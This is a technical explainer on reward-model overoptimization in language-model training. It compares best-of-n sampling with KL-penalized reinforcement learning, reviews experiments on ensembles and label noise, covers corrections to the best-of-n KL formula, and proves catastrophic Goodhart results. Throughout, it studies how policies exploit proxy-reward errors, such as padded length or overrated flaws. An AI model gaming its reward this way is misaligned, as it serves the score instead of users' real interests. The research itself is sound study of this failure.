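The two methods look far more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, which makes sense because both optimize that score directly. Early on, reinforcement learning still has the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so best-of-n gives better answers at the same proxy reward. Later, reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n does. But to benefit from that peak, someone has to stop training at the right point, and with a real reward model they can't see the gold curve.

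OpenAI reports that best-of-n improves answers more per nat than reinforcement learning at a small KL, but needs far more computation at a large KL. To match the roughly 10 nats that reinforcement learning typically reached before the true reward fell, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples. Matching the quality of reinforcement learning's answers would take fewer samples, because best-of-n needs fewer nats for the same improvement.

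However, best-of-n takes a lot of compute when n is large. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. This is 42 minutes per prompt, for a policy with only 1.4 billion parameters. One more nat of KL divergence would raise this to almost two hours. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this extra sampling for each query, so its compute advantage grows with the number of queries.

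### Does a KL penalty change the picture?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, although practitioners normally use one. In December 2022, a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, prompted a dispute about this on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

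A commenter, davidad, argued that filtering a model's outputs, as best-of-n does, is safer than training on the same feedback. People reward answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text such answers also tend to be coherent and consistent with other information. Filtering preserves this correlation because it chooses among ordinary outputs, whereas training can make answers look better reasoned without making them more coherent or consistent. Erik Jenner illustrated this with two positively correlated, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. Drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest X will probably give an unusually high Y as well. But if the process is changed only to raise the average X, Y stays the same as before.

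Buck saw no general reason why training with a KL penalty should do more damage than filtering. The ideal result of such training is exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its scaled reward. Like filtering, this only reweights responses the reference policy already produces. In his view, which method does more damage at a given reward would depend on how the judge's score and the true value vary together.

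LawrenceC, another commenter, described a case where the two methods give very different results. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one defective sentence has a reward of 100,000. Picking at random among the sentences with rewards above 99 produces the defective one about once in 10,000 times. Exponential tilting gives the defective sentence most of the probability unless the penalty is above roughly 7,200 per nat. At that strength, the best ordinary sentence is only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training achieves almost nothing. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so the size of the error doesn't affect it.

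Buck then cited the paper's finding that proxy and gold scores have a similar relationship under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC replied that at equal proxy reward, the reinforcement learning policy has a much larger KL. davidad objected that this wouldn't hold with a KL penalty, which the paper had used in only one set of runs, though he later marked the comment as one he no longer endorsed. LawrenceC pointed out that even in those runs, reinforcement learning needed a significantly larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward.

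In those runs, Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the penalty. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, so davidad was right that a penalty brings reinforcement learning somewhat closer to best-of-n by that measure. But the curves of gold score against KL overlapped for different penalties, so stopping an unpenalized run early would have given the same gold score as adding a penalty. Because the extra proxy reward only widened the gap between r and r*, the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

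A reader of the paper's forum post was shocked that runs with and without a penalty could reach the same gold score but different proxy rewards, since they must then have produced different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation, but guessed that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps "do something weird". They had seen the same behavior in other environments, but also had some evidence that it doesn't occur under other training settings, and they trusted this result less than the rest of the paper.

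The measurements don't clearly favor either side of the dispute. If training tends to break useful correlations, reinforcement learning should have a lower gold score than best-of-n at equal proxy reward. It does at first, but its gold score later reaches a higher peak. Sam Marks built a more detailed example in which training does worse than filtering, but he doubted that it explained the observed overoptimization, because true quality also falls under best-of-n, where the mechanism in his example doesn't operate.

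### The same test with open models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with publicly available models and tested whether an ensemble of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. This study and that of Gao and colleagues are now historical results on small models. The trends may have carried over to the far larger models of 2026, but we can't assume that the particular values of n and KL did. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their equations might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

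Coste and colleagues trained some proxies on clean labels and others on data in which they had reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With clean labels, they found it hard to observe any overoptimization under best-of-n, even at their largest n of 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had described. The n at which the gold score peaks therefore depends on label noise as well as the size of the reward model, and clean synthetic labels probably make a large n look safer than it is.

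The random seed used in training also mattered. Among five proxies with the same size and data but different seeds, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with a lower loss did. This is evidence against using that loss to decide how far to optimize against a particular reward model, at least when the differences in loss are small.

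Each committee, or ensemble, consisted of five such proxies. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or taking the mean and subtracting a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses whose scores differ between proxies. The last two methods are conservative because one proxy's large overestimate isn't enough to give a response a high combined score.

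Under best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The plain mean still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved on the average single proxy's final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The second figure somewhat overstates the ensembles' advantage because it compares final scores at n = 12,500, where single proxies trained on noisy labels tend to be past their peak. A single proxy with a well-chosen n would have done better. Using an ensemble affects how much the gold score suffers as KL increases, although the KL at a given n stays the same.

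Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. This fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. A strong penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but it does not raise the peak, whereas a better reward signal does.

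With noisy labels, the ensemble that subtracts the variance won this share of prompts against policies that used a single proxy, according to the gold model:

| Size of each proxy (parameters) | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, where each proxy was about as large as the policy. Shortly after publishing their paper, Gao and colleagues had guessed that ten reward models with 10 million parameters each, trained in the simple way, would do a lot worse than one with 100 million. Coste and colleagues didn't test that guess, because they compared an ensemble of five proxies with a single proxy the size of one member, not with one five times as large.

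The two optimizers also failed in different ways. Coste and colleagues asked which airport is closest to Seattle. With a single proxy, best-of-n returned a short answer that named the right airport but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. PPO returned a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The proxies apparently rewarded length, and PPO could push the policy toward much longer answers than best-of-n was likely to sample.

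Their results don't establish how best-of-n and PPO compare at equal KL, because they measured KL differently for each. For best-of-n they used the exact formula. For PPO they averaged half the square of the log ratio, which fluctuates less than the log ratio itself and can't be negative, but is accurate only while the trained policy stays close to the initial one. If every response had a log ratio of 10, the KL would be 10 nats and this estimate would be 50. Many of their PPO charts extend to 150 on this scale, so they are weak evidence of how those policies compare with best-of-n at 8.4 nats.

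Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, raised another objection to the PPO curves. Coste and colleagues measured KL and reward at successive points in a training run, but a policy partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at its KL. Longer training with a suitable penalty could produce a better policy at the same KL. The objection also applies to Gao and colleagues, who took most of their reinforcement learning curves from training runs, but their penalty experiments partly answer it. Penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which is consistent with the objection, but not a higher gold score.

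Eisenstein and colleagues were also less optimistic about ensembles. They used real human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and tested best-of-n with n up to 64. Their reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two from different pretraining runs chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, as Coste and colleagues' did. But no ensemble could correct an error that all its members made. Assistant models optimized for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summarization models wrote too much when optimized for quality and too little when optimized for factual accuracy.

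## 2024: the formula proves to be an upper bound

In the earlier example, a model has two equally likely responses, "heads" and "tails", and heads scores higher. Best-of-n returns tails only if every draw is tails, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy gets closer to always answering heads, so its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, but never exceeds it. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows without limit. It gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, while the true KL is 0.69 in both cases.

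In January 2024, Beirami and colleagues used this example to show that a widely used formula for the KL is not exact. They cite six earlier works that treat it as exact, including papers by Stiennon, Gao, Coste and their colleagues. They proved that the formula is an upper bound, worked out how far off it can be, and proposed a better estimate. Their ICML 2025 version adds results on win rates.

### The exact best-of-n probabilities

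The earlier derivation gave each response a rank between 0 and 1 and assumed that no response was likely enough to turn up twice. We can drop that assumption by lining up all possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1, from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and giving each a stretch as long as its probability under the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible responses and that no two have the same score. Drawing a response is the same as picking a random point on the interval and returning the response whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n is the same as picking n random points and returning the response at the highest one.

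The highest of n points lies at or below t with probability tⁿ. It therefore falls in a stretch that runs from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. This gives the exact probability of every response under best-of-n:

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the rank u from the earlier derivation, the share of draws that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower. The two differ by the probability of y itself. For a model with three possible responses and n = 4, the calculation is:

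| Response | Stretch | Reference probability | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3⁴ = 0.008 |
| Middle score | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648 |
| Highest score | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 |

The KL between the last two columns is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Theorists still use this expression. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it with its continuous counterpart, the factor n · u^(n−1) from the earlier derivation.

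### Why the formula can only be too high

The formula is the exact KL for the random points. Turning points into responses merges all the points in the stretch that stands for each response, which can lower the KL but not raise it. With the coin, the points 0.51 and 0.99 both stand for heads. Best-of-10 makes the highest point about 390 times as likely to fall near 0.99 as near 0.51, but the user sees heads either way. Much of the selection is between identical answers and has no effect on the output.

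The KL over points is the sum of the KL over responses, which is the quantity of interest, and a second term, which is the amount by which the formula overstates it. The second term measures how unevenly the winning point is distributed within the winning response's stretch, averaged over winning responses. It can't be negative because it is an average of KL divergences between the point's distribution within each stretch and a uniform one. For the coin at n = 10, it accounts for slightly more than half of the 1.40 nats.

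Applying the same mapping to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, a general principle called the data processing inequality.

### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true KL from above:

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ π_ref(y)² ≤ 2n(n − 1)δ

where δ is the largest probability that the reference policy gives to any single response. The sum in the middle is the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the middle expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs. So the formula is accurate whenever the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat.

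Long responses usually meet this condition easily. If even the most likely 100-token response has an average probability of 0.7 per token, its total probability is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gap is negligible even at n = 60,000. For a ten-token response with the same average, δ is about 0.03. The bound for best-of-64 is then over 200 nats, too large to be useful because the formula itself gives only 3.17.

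The upper bound on the gap is often much larger than the gap itself, so a large value doesn't mean that the formula is far off. With 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the bound is 200 nats, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. Showing that the formula fails requires a lower bound on the gap.

That bound depends on the probability of the highest-scoring response, p. When n is very large, best-of-n nearly always returns that response, so the KL approaches log(1/p), which it can never exceed. The formula keeps growing like log n − 1, so the gap grows like log(n·p) once n·p is large. If p is 1%, the true KL can't exceed 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000.

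If the output the reward model scores highest is rare, the KL can level off as n grows and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL levels off early, at about log 4, or 1.4 nats, because best-of-n already returns the best of the four common outputs nearly every time. It rises again only when n is around 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear among the draws. The formula increases smoothly throughout, so for much of that range it gives a growing KL while the policy barely changes.

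The formula is close for long, varied responses such as essays or detailed explanations, but inaccurate for one-word answers, multiple-choice questions, and prompts that nearly always get the same reply. Within a single dataset, the same n may therefore produce a KL divergence of several nats on one prompt and almost zero on another, although the formula gives the same value for both.

### Estimating the KL from the winning response

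The exact probabilities are hard to use with a real language model, because F(y) depends on the scores of every response the model could write. The reference policy's probability for the winning response, ε, is much easier to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Beirami and colleagues estimate the KL from ε and n alone.

Their simpler estimate uses the fact that best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. A response with probability ε appears with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by at most (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε. The estimate is the average logarithm of this factor, which they proved is at least as large as the KL. It is accurate when n is large enough for the top response to be drawn many times. For long responses, though, ε is tiny and the factor is almost exactly n, so the estimate is about log n, nearly one nat too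 high.

Their main estimator removes that error. It treats the winner as if it were the highest-scoring of all possible responses, with a stretch from 1 − ε to 1, and treats everything below it as a continuum:

estimate = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The first term is the integral that gives the original formula, taken up to 1 − ε instead of 1. The second is the contribution of the winner as a single response. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to the original formula. For the coin at n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats, and the true value is 0.685.

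The expression is a proven upper bound on the KL when ε is the probability of the highest-scoring of all possible responses. Nobody knows that probability for a language model, so the estimator uses the probability of the response that won among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate lies between zero and the original formula. They conjecture that its average is still at least as large as the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it. The original formula is therefore still the safe choice for someone who needs a guaranteed upper bound.

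They first tested the estimator on models with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 equally likely responses, where they could compute the exact KL. The results for 100 responses, in nats, work out as follows:

| n | Exact KL | New estimator | Original formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 8.21 |

The exact KL levels off once n passes the number of possible responses. The original formula stays close to the exact KL until about that point, then exceeds it by an amount that grows without limit.

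Equally likely responses make an easy test, because ε is the same whichever one is selected. When probabilities differ widely, the estimate can vary a lot between runs, depending on whether a rare, high-scoring response appears. Every estimate for best-of-64 lies between 0 and 3.17 nats, so its standard deviation is at most 1.6, and averaging over 100 independent runs reduces that to at most 0.16.

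The researchers also tried Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open language model from Google, at a temperature of 1. They used four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, which asked for the function of a computer motherboard, three tips for staying healthy, the capital of France, and a yes/no question made from "It is going to rain tomorrow." The reward was the response's log-probability under Gemma. On the two prompts with the most predictable answers, including the capital of France, the original formula was too high even at n of about 20. The new estimate was much lower and close to the tighter upper bound. To calculate that bound, they used 100 samples to bound the top response's probability. A second test, which rewarded the shortest response, showed similar trends.

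Beirami and colleagues describe these prompts as cherry-picked, and the choice of reward also favors their point. Rewarding log-probability gives the most likely response the highest score, so p is as large as it can be. A learned reward model that gives higher scores to long, detailed answers would usually give its top score to a much less likely response, and the original formula would stay accurate up to a larger n. The tests show that the problem occurs with a real language model, but not how often it occurs with the reward models people use.

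### The win rate of best-of-n

Researchers often report a win rate against the reference policy instead of an average reward. When the proxy reward is the judge, n limits the win rate too. Draw n + 1 responses from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n, and keep one as its opponent. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so without ties the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate of best-of-n is

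n/(n + 1).

The win rate formula, n/(n + 1), gives 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that repeated responses can only lower the win rate, by at most (n − 1)δ/2. This bound grows with n, while the one for the KL formula grows with n², so the win rate formula is reliable over a wider range of n. When n is very large, the win rate approaches 1 − p/2. In the coin example, best-of-n then always answers heads, which beats tails half the time and ties with heads half the time, for a win rate of 75%.

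Because r is the judge, a high win rate is only weak evidence about r*. For WebGPT, best-of-64 has a theoretical win rate of up to 98.5% under its reward model, but people preferred the best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time. Disagreement among people probably explains some of the difference, and error in the reward model explains the rest. Like the KL formula, n/(n + 1) doesn't depend on how good the reward model is.

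If repeats are negligible, the two formulas combine into an ideal curve on which a win rate of τ corresponds to a KL of log[τ/(1 − τ)] + 1/τ − 2. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n never exceeds this curve's win rate at a given KL. Repeats reduce both the KL and the win rate. In the coin example, best-of-n approaches a 75% win rate at 0.69 nats, where the ideal curve is at 81%. For a model with predictable answers, plotting both formulas would therefore overstate how well best-of-n performs, and plotting the measured win rate against the KL formula would understate it.

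### Sampling until a score passes a threshold

Instead of drawing a fixed number of responses, as best-of-n does, one can keep drawing until a response reaches a fixed score, Φ. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat". If each draw reaches Φ with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average. It returns a random response from those that qualify, so its KL is exactly log(1/w) and its win rate by the proxy reward is 1 − w/2.

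With w = 1/n, this procedure keeps exactly the top 1/n of the distribution, which is how OpenAI's rough derivation pictured best-of-n. The two methods compare as follows when repeats are rare:

| Method | Average draws | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that half of draws reach | 2 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Threshold that a quarter of draws reach | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% |
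| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |

Best-of-n has a higher win rate than threshold sampling at nearly equal KL but a lower one for the same number of draws, so the better choice depends on whether compute or KL is more limited. Beirami and colleagues suggest that combining the two might balance compute, reward and KL better than either does alone.

With threshold sampling, the number of draws, M, gives an unbiased estimate of the KL, namely 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw qualifies. The estimate requires no token probabilities and stays unbiased when responses repeat.

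A fixed threshold is harder to use across many prompts. A reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt, so the same Φ might accept half of the responses to one prompt and one in a million to another. The compute and the KL would vary just as widely. But a fixed threshold doesn't favor extreme scores over ones that barely qualify, whereas best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring response in its sample.

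### Continuous outputs, tied scores and other extensions

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that there are finitely many possible responses and that no two have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a proof that needs neither assumption and also applies to continuous outputs, such as images from a diffusion model.

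The proof starts with n independent draws from an exponential distribution. An increasing function turns each draw into a proxy reward with the right distribution. Because the function preserves order, it also turns the largest draw into the largest reward. A second mapping, which may be random, turns rewards back into responses. By the data processing inequality, neither step can increase the KL. The KL between the largest of n exponential draws and a single draw is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so the KL of best-of-n can't be larger.

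The second mapping exists only if responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities under best-of-n, which they do if the system breaks ties at random. Mroueh also identified when the formula is exact: each response must have its own score, there must be infinitely many possible responses, and the scores must vary continuously, without gaps or clusters.

The same argument gives upper bounds on other measures of how far the policy moves. One is the KL divergence with the expectation taken under the reference policy instead of the best-of-n policy, which is at most n − 1 − log n. For best-of-64 this bound is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. It is larger because best-of-n makes low-scoring responses extremely rare, and an expectation under the reference policy gives those responses far more weight.

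Mroueh also used the bound to derive a limit on the gain in proxy reward. If the scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-64, that limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and the actual gain is about 2.3 if the scores follow a bell curve. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. Mroueh and Nitsure presented a later version of the paper under the same title at ICLR 2026.

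Beirami and colleagues extended their bound to blockwise best-of-n, which draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. Its KL is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. For a 48-token summary written in three blocks of 16 tokens with n = 4, that limit is 1.91 nats. Best-of-4 on whole summaries generates the same number of tokens, but its limit is 0.64 nats. When selection happens several times within a response, the optimization budget depends on the number of blocks as well as n.

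### Which way the correction moves older comparisons

Researchers now generally treat the formula as an upper bound, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) credits both proofs with the change. In most earlier charts, researchers measured the reward or win rate of best-of-n directly and took only its KL from the formula. Using the true KL instead keeps each best-of-n point at the same height and moves it left, if it moves at all. The published curves therefore overstated the KL of best-of-n and understated its advantage per nat. The reinforcement learning points don't change because their KL never came from the formula.

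In the experiments of Stiennon, Gao and their colleagues, reinforcement learning needed a larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. An error in the formula can't explain this difference, because correcting the formula makes it larger. Theorists later found that best-of-n also comes close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL.

The size of the correction depends on how often responses repeated. It was probably tiny for WebGPT, which had long answers and small n. It could be larger for the summarization project, because the summaries were short and n went up to 2,048. Gao and colleagues' run with n up to 60,000 is the most likely to need a large correction, particularly on prompts with short answers, such as the riddle about the sponge.

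Where the correction matters, it compresses the KL axis most at large n, so best-of-n also lowers the gold score more per nat after the peak than the chart shows. The fitted constants α and β would change with the axis, but the best n would not, because researchers set n and measure the gold score at each value without using the formula.

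## Since 2024: why equal KL need not mean equal overoptimization

When Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL, true reward followed a different curve for each method. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that "not all nats are equal". From 2024 on, theorists worked out why. Some proved that best-of-n is a form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which at first makes the difference more puzzling. Others showed how much damage a policy can do with very few nats.

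### Best-of-n as exponential tilting

The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty β is exponential tilting of the reference policy:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The quantity 1/β is the strength of the tilting. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n · u^(n−1), if ties and repeats are negligible. Since u^(n−1) is the same as exp((n − 1) · log u),

πₙ(y) = π_ref(y) · n · exp((n − 1) · log u).

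Best-of-n is also an exponential tilting, where the reward is log u, the logarithm of the response's rank, and the strength is n − 1. Replacing every score with the logarithm of its rank, setting β to 1/(n − 1) and training perfectly would therefore give the best-of-n policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues derive this in *BOND* (2024), along with an exact version that allows for repeated responses. Repeats add a correction to the reward of at most log n/(n − 1), or 0.07 for n = 64.

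The log-rank reward is zero at the top of the ranking and falls steeply toward the bottom. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises it by 3.9, but moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.69. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to find outstanding ones. Like best-of-n, the reward depends only on the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property and the steep penalty for low ranks both make the reward harder to exploit than the raw score. The penalty probably helps less, because a badly overrated response is already near the top of the ranking.

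### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

The win rate of a policy against the reference policy is the average rank of its responses. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL therefore solves the usual KL-regularized problem with the rank u as the reward. The solution is again a tilting, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(c·u), where the constant c sets the KL. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared this optimum with best-of-n and found almost no difference. By their formulas, best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, and no policy with the same KL can exceed 67.6%. For best-of-4 the figures are 80% and 80.4%. At n = 16 the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

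The proof assumes that no two responses tie and that each response has a negligible probability, which is reasonable for long answers. A more important assumption is that the same reward is used to select responses and to judge which one wins. Best-of-n is nearly the best possible policy if that reward is r*, but if it is r, the theorem gives no information about when r* starts to fall.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and tilting by the raw reward, which is what reinforcement learning normally aims for, become similar policies as responses get longer. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and that the reward of a response is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. It also requires the number of samples to grow exponentially with length.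 For a 480-token answer, matching the per-token KL limit of best-of-64 on a 48-token summary would take 64¹⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁸.

The KL between the two policies divided by the number of tokens goes to zero, but the total KL can stay well above zero. For example, a gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer. The additive reward is the more serious restriction because it prevents a rare phrase from raising a response's score out of proportion to its length, which is an error that learned reward models do make.

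*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* lets each token depend on the preceding ones, but still requires the reward to be a sum of local terms. It also shows that, for a single draw from a continuous distribution, best-of-n and raw-reward tilting are identical only if the scores have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it, since r is then a linear function of log u. Bell-curve scores have no maximum, so the match isn't exact for them. According to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), best-of-n still approximates raw-reward tilting under strong assumptions, with a tilting strength that grows roughly as √(2 log n).

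Another result by Yang and colleagues does not depend on their assumptions about tokens. If a policy uses no more KL than the ideal tilted policy and its average reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most ε/β. When scores are normally distributed, the average reward of best-of-64 is less than 0.2 standard deviations below that of the ideal policy, so by this bound its divergence from the ideal policy is less than half a nat. In numerical tests with random models and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence did not exceed 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000.

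Two policies can be close by these divergences and still differ enormously in how often they produce a particular rare response, even though the results above suggest that equal KL should mean nearly equal behavior. The divergences are averages over the responses that best-of-n returns, and best-of-n almost never returns the rarest ones.

### An n-fold limit on rare responses

A response with probability p appears among the n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. So best-of-n can raise the probability of any response, or type of response, at most n-fold. The exact expressions in Beirami et al. and Sessa et al. both imply this limit.

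A KL limit works differently. KL is an average log ratio, so a policy can make one rare response vastly more probable if it leaves most other responses roughly as they were. The following example comes from calculation, not from an experiment. Suppose that one response in a million from the reference policy has a certain flaw, such as a fabricated quotation that the reward model finds impressive. Best-of-64 returns a flawed response at most 6.4 times in 100,000. Now take a second policy that returns flawed responses with probability q and otherwise chooses among the rest in their original proportions. Its KL is

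q · log(q / 0.000001) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.999999).

This equals 3.17 nats, the KL of best-of-64, when q is about 0.27. The second policy then returns the flaw 27% of the time, over 4,000 times as often as best-of-64 does at the same KL. Making the flaw rarer lowers the second policy's rate much less than it lowers best-of-64's. If only one response in a billion has the flaw, best-of-64 returns it at most 6.4 times in 100 million, while the second policy can still return it about 18% of the time.

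Whether reinforcement learning would aim for such a policy depends on how far the reward model overrates the flaw. Suppose that all other scores follow a bell curve, and choose β so that the ideal tilted policy has a KL of 3.17 nats. The share of flawed responses is then:

| Score of the flawed responses | Best-of-64 | Ideal tilted policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.006% | 0.008% |
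| 5 standard deviations | 0.006% | 1.2% |
| 10 standard deviations | 0.006% | 22% |

A moderate error affects the tilted policy and best-of-64 about equally. As the error grows, the tilted policy approaches the 27% maximum, while best-of-64 stays where it was. A forum commenter made a similar point in 2022 using a single absurdly overrated sentence, but the table shows that the gap also appears with less extreme errors.

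The limit applies to excellent responses as well as flawed ones. If one response in a million contains a brilliant solution, best-of-64 will almost never return it. Reinforcement learning can make such a solution common if the reward model scores it highly.

The limit also gives little protection against flaws that are already fairly common. If 2% of the reference policy's responses have a flaw and the reward model scores those responses above all others, best-of-64 returns a flawed response 73% of the time. This helps explain why the true reward falls under best-of-n too. The protection weakens as n grows, and at n = 60,000 a one-in-a-million flaw can appear in nearly 6% of answers.

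### When errors have heavy tails

The worst case in the table needed a few nats of KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that under some conditions it needs almost none. The result depends on the tail of the distribution of e, the error in r = r* + e. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A bell curve has a light tail.

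If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward, some policy achieves it with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. One can prove this by choosing a very high score t and making scores above it slightly more common. For example, if scores above t have probability 1/t² under the reference policy, a score above 1,000 has a one in a million chance. A policy that raises this chance to 1% gains about 20 points of average proxy reward with a KL of 0.08 nats. With t at one million, a policy can gain the same 20 points by producing such scores only once in 100,000 responses, with a KL of 0.00015 nats. If the tail were light, with probability e^(−t) of a score above t, gaining 20 points would require a KL of at least about 17 nats.

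A policy that changes only one response in 100,000 has almost the same average true reward as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which proxy reward grows without limit but true reward is no better than before. A KL penalty can't prevent it, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is almost zero. OpenAI's 2022 post had touched on the subject in a footnote about heavy tails, attached to a remark that best-of-n gets more out of a small KL budget than reinforcement learning does.

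If e is light-tailed and independent of r*, and r* is light-tailed with no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the ideal policy's average true reward without limit. Independence is a demanding condition because it requires overrated responses to be no better or worse than others on average. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, a flaw that raises r and lowers r* clearly violates it.

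Best-of-n is safe from heavy tails only up to a point. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that accepts a random response with a proxy reward above a threshold, much like the threshold sampling that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n. If the error is independent of r* and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the reference policy, because the accepted responses are the ones with the largest errors. Best-of-n keeps roughly the top 1/n of responses, so it should behave the same way as n grows, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Because of the n-fold limit, best-of-n needs many nats of KL divergence, and exponentially many samples, to reach the region that a tilted policy can reach with almost no KL divergence.

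Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case. Best-of-n implicitly optimizes log rank, which cannot exceed zero, so its objective already has the bound they recommend.

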